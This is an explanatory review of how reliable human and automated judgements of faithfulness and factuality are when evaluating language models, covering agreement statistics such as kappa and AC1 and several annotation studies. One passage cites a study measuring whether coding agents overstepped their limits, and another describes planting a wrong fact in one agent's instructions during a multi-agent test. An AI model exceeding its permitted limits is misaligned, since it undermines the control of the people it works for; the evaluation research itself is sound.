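# How reliable are judgements of faithfulness and factuality in the evaluation of language models?

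## What is being judged, and what would make the judgement reliable?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains errors. To find out how often, researchers give a model a fixed set of questions or documents, known as a benchmark, and collect what it writes. An evaluator, either a person or another program, then decides which statements are accurate. Researchers combine these decisions into a score, which people use to compare models.

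Faithfulness, also called grounding, means that a given source supports everything in a text, even if the source is wrong. The source may be a document the user supplied or passages a search system retrieved. Factuality means that what the text says is true of the world. Evaluators often check a text one claim at a time. A claim is a single checkable statement, and the evaluator's decision on it is called a verdict.

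Suppose a tourist office's leaflet says, "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. It opened in 1899." The year is a misprint for 1889. A chatbot given the leaflet answers a visitor's question about the tower with, "The tower, which stands on the Champ de Mars, opened in 1899. It served as the entrance to a world's fair." An evaluator of faithfulness would accept the location and the date, but reject the remark about the world's fair because the leaflet doesn't mention it. An evaluator of factuality would accept the location and the remark, which is true, but reject the date. Both would report two good claims out of three.

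The distinction entered common use through research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark every unsupported stretch of text in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called such text an intrinsic hallucination if it garbled material from the article and an extrinsic hallucination if it brought in something new. An addition that happened to be true was a "factual hallucination". They found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate factual hallucinations, and argued for tolerating them. The choice made little difference with the models of 2020, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. As models' background knowledge improves, what they add will more often be factual but not faithful to the article.

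Researchers use "hallucination" to mean different things. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. In one of its examples, a model is given a document that says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars. If the model answers "Paris" from that document, it is hallucinating by this definition, even though the answer is correct. Other researchers use the word for factual errors. Comparing results across benchmarks therefore "partly compares definitions rather than methods" (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026).

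Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as formulas. Let $a$ be an answer, $c$ any claim in it, and $R$ the short reference answer that comes with a benchmark question. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $\neg c$ is the claim's denial. A value of 1 marks a bad answer:

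$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if, for some } c,\; R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if, for some } c,\; R \models \neg c \text{ or } c \text{ is specific, checkable and untrue}$$

An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes a claim that the reference doesn't mention. It fails on factuality only if a claim contradicts the reference or is false. If the reference for the colour of a clear sky is "blue", the answer "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the faithfulness formula but passes the factuality one. The factuality formula still depends on the reference, so if $R$ were the misprinted leaflet, a chatbot that gave the correct year would count as wrong.

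### The attribution standard

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) contains a widely used definition of faithfulness, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* passes if a "generic hearer", an imagined ordinary reader, would affirm "According to the source, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. With the leaflet as the source, "The tower opened in 1899" passes, but "The tower served as the entrance to a world's fair" fails. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out factuality, treating the trustworthiness of the source as a separate question for a separate measure.

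Much of their definition deals with meaning in context. If a chatbot is discussing George Harrison's first solo album and adds "he was 25 years old", annotators have to check the full statement that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The human procedure has two stages. Annotators first read the output, with any preceding conversation but without the source, and decide whether they can understand all of it. Hiding the source matters because readers who can see it tend to clarify a vague sentence for themselves without noticing. Annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the output. The whole output fails if any phrase is unsupported or the wording is misleading. Five annotators rate each item, and the majority decides.

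A text can fail this test and still be good. When Rashkin and colleagues applied it to summaries of news articles, a program that copied sentences from them scored 99.4%, while highlights that journalists had written for the same kind of article scored 54.1%.

The generic hearer is also an idealisation, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket, and a summary crediting him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would see the summary as fully supported, and the definition does not specify how much outside knowledge the hearer may use.

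### Three kinds of evaluator

Human annotators are the oldest and slowest kind of judge. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators, who still needed more than four minutes per summary at the end of the project, after practice on hundreds of items.

A trained classifier is a comparatively small model built for this one task. It takes a source and a claim and returns a probability that the source supports the claim. A cut-off, commonly 0.5, turns that probability into a verdict. Many classifiers descend from work on natural language inference, the problem of deciding whether one text implies another. The MiniCheck family is a current example. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared its largest member with GPT-4 Turbo, a far more general OpenAI model, on a collection of human-labelled datasets. The classifier's average accuracy was 77.4% and GPT-4 Turbo's was 76.2%,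 with accuracy on supported and unsupported claims weighted equally.

The remaining kind of judge is a general language model with a judging prompt, represented here by GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt defines the error to look for, supplies the source and the text to be judged, and specifies the form of the reply. In one prompt, Valjakka and colleagues define a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or fails to support, and they instruct the model to use no outside knowledge and to reply with 0 or 1. "Automated judge" covers both the classifiers and the general models.

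### One check, from source to score

Take the leaflet and the chatbot's answer again, and suppose the benchmark is about faithfulness.

An evaluator first has to choose the unit to judge, because that choice can change the score even when nobody disagrees about the facts. The answer scores 67% when judged by claim, because the leaflet supports two of its three claims. It scores 50% when judged by sentence, because one of its two sentences passes, and 0% when judged as a whole, because it contains an unsupported claim. Each unit also has to make sense on its own. "It served as the entrance to a world's fair" can't be checked until someone replaces "it" with "the tower".

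The source may need dividing too. A leaflet fits into any judge's input, but a long report may not, and some classifiers then work through it in chunks. Godbole and Jia write the rule as

$$A(d,c) = \max_{k} A(d^{(k)}, c)$$

where $A$ is the judge's verdict (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported), $d$ the document and $d^{(k)}$ its $k$-th chunk. In words, a claim passes if any one chunk supports it. A claim that draws on page 2 and page 40 together can then fail although the report supports it. On long documents, the largest MiniCheck model gave the verdict "supported" about 6% less often when Godbole and Jia forced it to read in chunks.

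Valjakka and colleagues found the largest effects when they changed the judge's instructions. They used 300 answers from a small model, Mistral-7B, to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator checking factuality had found errors in 153 and passed 147. The researchers gave these answers to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, with the prompt described above, which tells the judge to flag anything unsupported. It flagged all 153 bad answers, but also 144 of the 147 good ones. With a prompt that told it to flag only contradictions and specific false details, it wrongly flagged 40 good answers and missed 17 bad ones. Much of the problem came from extra detail in the answers. When the researchers cut such detail in a separate test, the share of good answers flagged under the stricter prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. GPT-5.4 was arguably following its instructions,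 and its verdicts counted as errors only because the benchmark was meant to measure something else.

The choice of judge matters even when the instruction doesn't change. Given the same strict prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of the 147 good answers and missed 18 of the bad ones.

The same request can also produce different verdicts from one run to the next, because a general language model usually picks its words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three judges the same summaries three times each, with the same prompt and settings, and none fully repeated its own verdicts.

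Last, a rule has to combine the verdicts into a result for each answer, and these results are averaged to give the model's score. A benchmark may report the share of claims that pass, or it may pass an answer only if every claim in it does. The strict rule magnifies small faults in the judge. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten supported claims passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so about four in ten such answers fail. The strict rule can also magnify errors in a system's favour. On one dataset of summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a system's error rate by as much as 12.9 percentage points when they counted claims, and by as much as 29.8 when they counted whole responses.

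### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how far a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. For verdicts on faithfulness and factuality it has three parts, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. Repeat agreement is how often one judge gives the same verdict twice on an identical request. Inter-rater agreement is how often different judges, human or automated, give the same verdict on the same item. Stability under rewording is whether a verdict survives when someone rephrases the instruction or the judged text and keeps the meaning. (The two prompts given to GPT-5.4 do not test this, since they put different questions.)

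Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences, in which random error makes a measurement unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. Usage varies, though, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the validity of a judge's verdicts as one component of the judge's reliability.

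A judge that answers "supported" to every claim will always repeat its verdicts, agree with a copy of itself, and be unaffected by rewording. On a benchmark where the sources support 90% of the claims, it will also be right 90% of the time without catching a single error. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring both how often a verdict stays the same under an edit that should not affect it and how often it changes under an edit that should. They tested judges on scientific claims that may overreach their evidence. An edit that should change the verdict might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins, and human annotators confirmed which edits altered the correct verdict. Across seven judges, with the cut-offs set so that every judge was stable, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that should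 not have affected them, but changed under only 31.9% of those that should have.

Repeat agreement can hide a bias in the same way, because a judge that always picked the response shown first would agree with itself perfectly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses, a different task from checking claims. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on repeat agreement while clearly favouring responses based on the order in which they were shown.

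Agreement between judges does not establish that a judgement is reliable either. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) had teams of three AI agents plan a trip, with a wrong destination planted in one agent's instructions. When every agent could read the others' messages, the hallucination rate measured by the judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and it looked as if the error was spreading. But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including a sentence in which one agent pointed out another's mistake. Rodrigues had three judges from three companies relabel the saved messages, separating errors that an agent asserted from errors that it merely reported. When both kinds were counted, the three judges reproduced most of the rise (0.200). When only asserted errors were counted, the change was −0.021, too small to distinguish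 from zero, and Rodrigues withdrew the earlier claim that errors had spread. However, the correction rests on only ten trials with shared messages, nobody has yet checked the new labels by hand, and some later trials showed a slight rise in asserted errors.

Human labels are open to the same objection. Researchers mostly validate an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the human verdicts may not be valid either, since studies often define their criteria vaguely and leave annotators to interpret them. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators independently applied a written definition of factual correctness and gave the same verdict on 271 of 300 answers. They might have agreed just as often if the instructions had defined faithfulness to the reference instead, but their labels would have measured something else.

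## How is agreement measured, and why can the same data look good and bad?

Suppose raters A and B judge the same $N$ claims, each calling every claim "supported" or "unsupported". Let $a$ be the number of claims that both call supported and $d$ the number that both call unsupported. Percent agreement is the share of matching verdicts:

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

Some of those matches may mean nothing. Two raters who ignored the source and called 95% of the claims supported at random would still agree on about 90% of them. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this effect. They subtract the agreement that chance would produce, $P_e$, and divide by the largest value the difference could take:

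$$\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative number means less.

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share this formula and differ only in how they estimate $P_e$. Kappa takes each rater's habits as given. If A says "supported" at a rate $p_A$ and B at a rate $p_B$, two independent raters with those habits would match with probability

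$$P_e^{\kappa} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

AC1 starts from the average of the two rates, $q = (p_A+p_B)/2$:

$$P_e^{AC1} = 2q(1-q)$$

Kilem Gwet reasoned that raters agree by chance only when one of them is unsure and guesses. He estimated the share of guesses as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of one of the two labels, and assumed that half of the guesses match. The estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same. So when one label dominates, most of the agreement counts as genuine under his coefficient, AC1, but as chance under kappa.

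Two invented sets of 100 answers show how far apart the coefficients can be.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 90 | 45 |
| Both say "unsupported" | 0 | 45 |
| Only A says "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided set, each rater says "supported" 95 times. Kappa's chance term is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is $-0.005/0.095$, or about −0.05. AC1's chance term is $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, so AC1 is $0.805/0.905$, or about 0.89. In the balanced set, both chance terms are 0.5 and both coefficients are 0.80.

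Both results for the lopsided set are correct. The raters agreed on nine answers in ten, but none of the ten answers marked "unsupported" got that verdict from both raters.

### When errors are rare

Verdicts on faithfulness often look like the lopsided set. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, evaluated two systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. They measured the skewness of the ratings, which is 0 for a symmetrical spread and grows as ratings pile up at the low end. Skewness was 0.09 for correctness, but 3.7 and 5.1 for two kinds of hallucination. Even much milder imbalance affects kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, calculated that kappa visibly differs from raw agreement once one label covers more than 60% of the items.

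If two raters each judge 95% of supported claims and 95% of unsupported claims correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of claims, whatever share is unsupported. When half of the claims are unsupported, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. When 5% are unsupported, kappa falls to 0.45 and AC1 rises to 0.89. Both coefficients therefore depend on the share of unsupported claims as well as on the raters' accuracy.

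When errors are rare, the raters' flags become less trustworthy even though, as people who favour AC1 point out, the raters themselves are no worse. On the balanced benchmark, when one rater flags a claim as unsupported, the other flags it too 90.5% of the time. When errors are rare, this happens only half the time, because half of each rater's flags are now false alarms. Kappa's fall reflects this drop, which matters to anyone who wants to find the unsupported claims.

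AC1 can be high even when a judge finds none of the unsupported claims. When 10% of the claims are unsupported, a judge that labels every claim "supported" has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.89, the same AC1 as in the lopsided set.

Medical researchers who promote AC1 report similar cases. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. For dependent personality disorder, one pair agreed that nine of ten patients did not have it and disagreed about the tenth. Agreement was 90%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues count this in favour of AC1, but the two clinicians did not agree that any patient had the disorder, so no coefficient could establish whether they would recognise it.

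Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04 while AC1 was 0.88. One evaluator never chose "community". The others chose it four and six times, and the published counts imply that they chose it for the same trial only once. On a question about trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 in general, but the low kappa on this question reflected a real weakness, since they also say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

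Researchers still disagree about which coefficient to prefer. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is useful when samples are small and labels are skewed. It also cites the objection that AC1 replaces kappa's model of chance with a different one rather than repairing kappa. The formula supports this objection, since AC1's term for chance agreement, $2q(1-q)$, is the probability that two independent raters who both say "supported" at the rate $q$ would *disagree*.

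### The same problem in evaluations of AI

Recent work on language models often explains a low kappa as a side effect of prevalence, without further analysis. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared automated judges with human annotators on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. For one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, kappa ranged from 0.85 on one measure to −0.02 on another. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to the fact that some violations are rare, which pushes chance agreement close to 1.

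This explains why a few disagreements matter so much, but it does not show that the judge is reliable. With two labels, kappa is negative only if the product of the two agreement counts is less than the product of the two disagreement counts. When the judge and the annotators both pass most items and rarely disagree, one shared flag is usually enough to make kappa positive. In the lopsided set, one shared "unsupported" verdict would raise kappa from −0.05 to 0.11, with agreement still at 90%. A judge that rarely disagrees with the annotators but has a negative kappa has therefore probably missed every violation they flagged.

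In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0.000 for some samples because one annotator had given every item the dominant label. The paper concludes from AC1 and raw agreement that reliability was strong throughout. But an annotator who never uses the rare label has not shown that they can recognise when it applies.

*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding events and objects in videos, doesn't report kappa. Second annotators checked its quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". They agreed with 91% of the decisions, and AC1 was 0.879. For surgery videos, the figures were 83% and 0.782. If each decision had two possible outcomes, the surgery figures imply a kappa between about 0.1 and 0.4. The published figures don't show how often both annotators rejected the same item.

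Kappa gives sensible values when the labels are spread out. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) extracts legal reasoning from court judgments and checks for invented citations. Its kappa values were erratic for quality ratings that nearly all fell into one category. For a measure based on counts with a wider spread, versions of kappa that give credit for near misses were 0.91 and 0.85.

### Twenty-one judges on a preference test

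Norman and colleagues provide the largest comparison of exact and chance-corrected agreement for automated judges. They tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had picked the better of two chatbot responses or declared a tie. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure, was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points lower than exact agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

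Chance correction accounts for only part of that gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts, and write that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but their own formula gives about 0.78. They also suggest that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Exact agreement excludes comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so rarely declaring a tie would lower a judge's kappa but not its exact agreement.

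Human judges show a similar contrast. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier report 82.7% agreement between them but only 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Correcting for chance would explain that gap only if two labels drawn at random from the same mix matched about two thirds of the time, which is unlikely when judges regularly use all three verdicts.

The size of the MT-Bench gap therefore doesn't carry over to faithfulness, where judges don't compare two responses and often can't declare a tie. RewardBench, another test in the same study, is a better guide because it has two labels in roughly equal numbers. If chance agreement is one half and observed agreement is $P_o$, kappa equals $2P_o - 1$, and the gap between agreement and kappa is the share of disagreements. The judges disagreed with RewardBench's labels about 9% of the time, and the average gap was about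 10 points.

RewardBench's standard set-up for judges of this kind puts the correct response first in every pair. The reference label therefore never varies, so every judge has a kappa of 0, however good it is. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order of the responses to get a usable measurement. Kappa would also be 0 on a faithfulness benchmark made up entirely of supported claims, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if the judge approved every claim.

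A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which records which response is objectively correct. JudgeBench is closer to a test of factuality, and Llama's good result on preferences was a poor guide to its result there. The judges were also much harder to tell apart on MT-Bench, where their kappas spanned 13.5 points, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench.

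### More raters, ordered scores and missing labels

Many evaluations have more than two raters or use a scale instead of two labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the coefficients that cover these cases.

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, and it estimates chance agreement from the pooled frequency of each label. Every item needs the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement, so it can cope with missing labels, and it also works with ordered categories and numerical scores. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance $D_e$:

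$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With two raters, unordered labels and no missing ratings, Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa and alpha also have the prevalence problem.

Weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters who use an ordered scale. It gives partial credit for near misses, so a 3 against a 4 is penalised less than a 1 against a 4. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the scores under linear weights, and to the square of that distance under quadratic weights. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

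The intraclass correlation, meant for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. One version measures the reliability of a single rater, and another measures the reliability of several raters' average score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports both for its human graders. The single-rater figure applies to the kind of individual grader the automated judge would replace, and the averaged figure applies to the reference score the researchers use to test the judge.

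Ordinary correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they match, so it can't replace any of these measures. A judge that marks every answer one point too low can correlate perfectly with the human graders and never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 automated judges with human annotators on the accuracy of 1,994 answers, added kappa for this reason.

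The legal study by Pradhan and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They had six automated judges rate the relevance of search results from 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with human ones. Llama 2 70B matched the human rating exactly only 26% of the time, the worst result of the six and about what random guessing would achieve if all four ratings were equally common. But its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.68, the second best, because it put the results in roughly the right order but used the scale differently. The same ratings from GPT-4o, the best judge, gave an unweighted kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70 and an AC2 of 0.78 with quadratic weights.

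Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead on skewed ratings and recommend AC2 together with rank correlation. The warning follows from alpha's formula, because $D_e$ shrinks towards zero as one rating dominates, but their data barely test it. The published comparison covers the relevance of search results, not the heavily skewed hallucination ratings, and alpha and AC2 put the same two judges at the top. Their recommendation also leaves open whether a judge with a high AC2 finds the rare hallucinations.

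### What counts as good agreement?

Papers often describe a coefficient in words. The most popular scale, from Landis and Koch in 1977, calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Wongpakaran and colleagues compare it with Altman's and Fleiss's scales. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, "good" on Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss's. The same value is just below the 0.8 that Haldar and Hockenmaier treat as the accepted threshold for alpha.

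These boundaries are not based on experiments. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged theirs were arbitrary, although they thought the scale would be useful in practice. Fixed boundaries also do not account for prevalence. Agreement between the two imagined raters who were right 95% of the time would be labelled "almost perfect" on the balanced benchmark and "moderate" on the one with few errors.

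The Landis and Koch labels fit AC1 even less well. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that they are inappropriate for AC1 and that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. *AnyGroundBench* nevertheless uses the labels for AC1, describing its agreement as "substantial to near-perfect". In a study of reworded claims, kappa was 0.25 and AC1 was 0.71, so the same agreement would be labelled "fair" using kappa and "substantial" using AC1.

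Agreement thresholds make more sense when they are based on how the verdicts will be used. A team ranking systems can tolerate a judge that is too strict, provided it is equally strict with all of them. But a team using a judge to block unsupported medical advice needs to know what share of unsupported claims the judge misses, which neither kappa nor AC1 measures.

### What to report

The most useful result a study with two labels can publish is the full table of verdicts, which has only four numbers. Valjakka and colleagues published these counts for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so readers can calculate how well each judge agreed with the human labels. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed on 52% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.02, and Opus 4.7 agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.69. The counts also show that GPT-5.4 caught every bad answer and Opus 4.7 did not, which readers couldn't tell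 from agreement or kappa. Readers need the same counts to correct a model's measured error rate for the judge's mistakes.

Papers on language technology often leave out agreement values, especially when the annotators were evaluating a model's output. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, which used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers.

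Alongside the table, a study should state how common each label is in the reference labels and in each rater's verdicts. It should also report percent agreement and at least two coefficients. For two raters and two labels, kappa and AC1 work well together because a wide gap between them is a sign that the labels are skewed. Weighted kappa and AC2 can serve the same purpose for ordered scores, and alpha is the practical choice when some labels are missing. Norman and colleagues recommend using the chance-corrected figure as the main result, but when errors are rare, it is more informative to lead with how often one rater's "unsupported" verdicts match the other's.

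Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval, as James advises. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used two language models to label research papers, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, and calculates intervals by recomputing the figures on 2,000 random resamples of the data. Intervals matter most when one label is rare. Zec and colleagues report a kappa of 0.04 for the question about individuals and communities, but its interval runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. A study in that position needs more examples of the rare label, because a different coefficient would still be calculated from the same few cases.

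## How closely do people agree, and what do they disagree about?

Researchers noticed early that people often disagree about faithfulness. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) paid online workers to compare machine-written summary sentences with the news articles behind them, and warned that agreement on this task is "relatively low". In a pilot, workers often disagreed about sentences that made no sense, such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday". Durmus and colleagues therefore had workers remove meaningless sentences before anyone judged faithfulness.

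Agreement remained weak. For BBC articles, which the summarising programs reworded heavily, an average of 70 to 72% of workers sided with the majority on each sentence. That is close to what guessing would produce, because a majority always contains more than half of the votes. Five workers checked each sentence's grammar, and if five also judged its faithfulness, deciding every vote by coin toss would give 69%. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the programs copied more of the original wording, the figure was 76 to 95%. The 95% is also close to what chance would produce, because 95% of all the votes on that program's sentences were "faithful".

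### Results from 0.29 to 0.98

Later studies report chance-corrected coefficients, which vary widely. The highest come from *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition in detecting false answers. Two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to label the answers of 17 models to 827 factual questions in Arabic. The lowest come from *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), in which three medical students judged whether 100 answers about patients' hospital discharge notes matched the reference answers.

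Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected ten models' summaries of short passages, concentrating on passages where automated judges had disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked each unsupported stretch of text as "benign" (an addition a reader would accept), "questionable" or "unwanted". Each annotator's verdict on a summary was the worst label they gave any part of it. *TofuEval* (2024) covers summaries of media interviews and meetings. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, studied the reasoning models gave for their answers to medical questions, and two of the three labelled claims from it. For *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, two annotators checked whether the documents supported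 each statement.

| Study | Labels | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | Hallucinated or not | Answers, separately for each of 17 models | Kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or unwanted | Summaries | Alpha 0.748 |
| | The same, with benign additions counted as consistent | Summaries | Alpha 0.679 |
| | The same, with "questionable" as a third label | Summaries | Alpha 0.58 |
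| *ragR* | Supported or not | 131, 175 and 77 statements | Kappa 0.60, 0.62 and 0.75 |
| Jang and colleagues | Supported, contradicted or not stated | 150 claims (factuality), 100 claims (faithfulness) | Kappa 0.41 and 0.44 |
| *TofuEval* | Consistent or not | Summaries of interviews and of meetings | Kappa 0.42 and 0.34 |
| Liao and colleagues | Match or mismatch | 100 answers | Kappa 0.287 |

### Why the results differ

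Annotators have an easier job when they are given a verified answer, because they can compare two texts instead of researching a fact. One question in the Arabic data is about the year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. One model's answer was "In the year 1945". Qabbani graduated that year, but from the University of Damascus, so the answer counts as a hallucination. An annotator who had looked up only the year could easily have marked the answer correct.

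An answer key doesn't guarantee agreement. The medical students also saw the reference answers, and their kappa was the lowest in the table. Liao and colleagues attribute this mainly to one reviewer, a first-year student who applied a stricter standard than the two who had finished their core clinical rotations. But those two also often disagreed with each other. The three students matched the majority verdict on 89, 87 and 80 of the 100 answers. With only two labels, any disagreement leaves exactly one student in the minority, so the students disagreed on 11 + 13 + 20 = 44 answers. The two more experienced students disagreed with each other on 24 of them.

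People can disagree about whether an open-ended answer matches the record. Liao and colleagues give an example in which the record has an exact potassium value and the answer is "Potassium was low". They count this as an error, but someone else could reasonably say that the two match.

Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. The specialists who labelled summaries for Bao and colleagues first worked independently, and alpha in that round could be as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements, and agreement rose sharply. The alphas in the table therefore appear to measure agreement after discussion.

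More labels give people more ways to disagree. The Arabic competition also used a second dataset, HalluTruthQA, where kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its exact type. Because these figures come from one dataset, they are easier to compare than figures from different studies. In the study by Bao and colleagues, alpha also falls from 0.748 to 0.58 as the number of labels grows, but the items seem to change too. The 0.748 covers only the labels "consistent" and "unwanted", so it measures agreement on cases that nobody found questionable.

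Prevalence also makes agreement harder to interpret. The annotators for *ragR* agreed on about 95% of the statements, but their kappas are modest because they judged nearly every statement supported. The corresponding AC1 values are all about 0.95. The two annotators in the study by Jang and colleagues agreed on only 64% of the claims. Their AC1 was 0.49 for factuality and 0.48 for faithfulness, not far above kappa, so skewed labels can't explain their low agreement.

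The studies also differ in language, subject and the quality of the models' writing, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. An experiment could isolate the effect of an answer key by giving the same items to similar raters with and without one. Most raters in these studies were students or researchers, so the results may not carry over to professional fact-checkers.

### People can agree and still miss errors

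People sometimes disagree because one finds an error that another overlooks. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) show how much results can depend on the choice of annotator. They used 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit, and counted a summary as faithful if at least three of four annotators passed it. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, passed 97% of the summaries. Freelancers from another site, Upwork, passed 64%, and the researchers themselves passed 45%.

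Subbiah and colleagues hired three Upwork freelancers, all of whom had completed a pilot exercise, to label every sentence in the summaries. The freelancers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. The researchers also tried two other methods on the same summaries. In one, three of the researchers labelled each summary independently and discussed their differences until they agreed. In the other, three new freelancers read a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4 before choosing their labels.

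Both methods found real errors that the first group had missed. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and she says yes, but by the end he has killed her and cut out her heart. The summary describes a man who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The first group did not flag this, although the mistake is obvious once someone points it out.

The other methods also had problems. Before their discussion, all three researchers agreed on only 46% of the labels. Their kappa was 0.27, a drop that Subbiah and colleagues attribute partly to judging whole summaries instead of sentences. Even after the discussion, the researchers caught only 52% of the unfaithful summaries that one of the first three freelancers had missed. GPT-4's suggestions helped the last group find more of these summaries, but also led them to accept some errors that weren't there. In the end, Subbiah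 and colleagues checked and merged the labels from all three methods by hand.

### Facts that the reader has to supply

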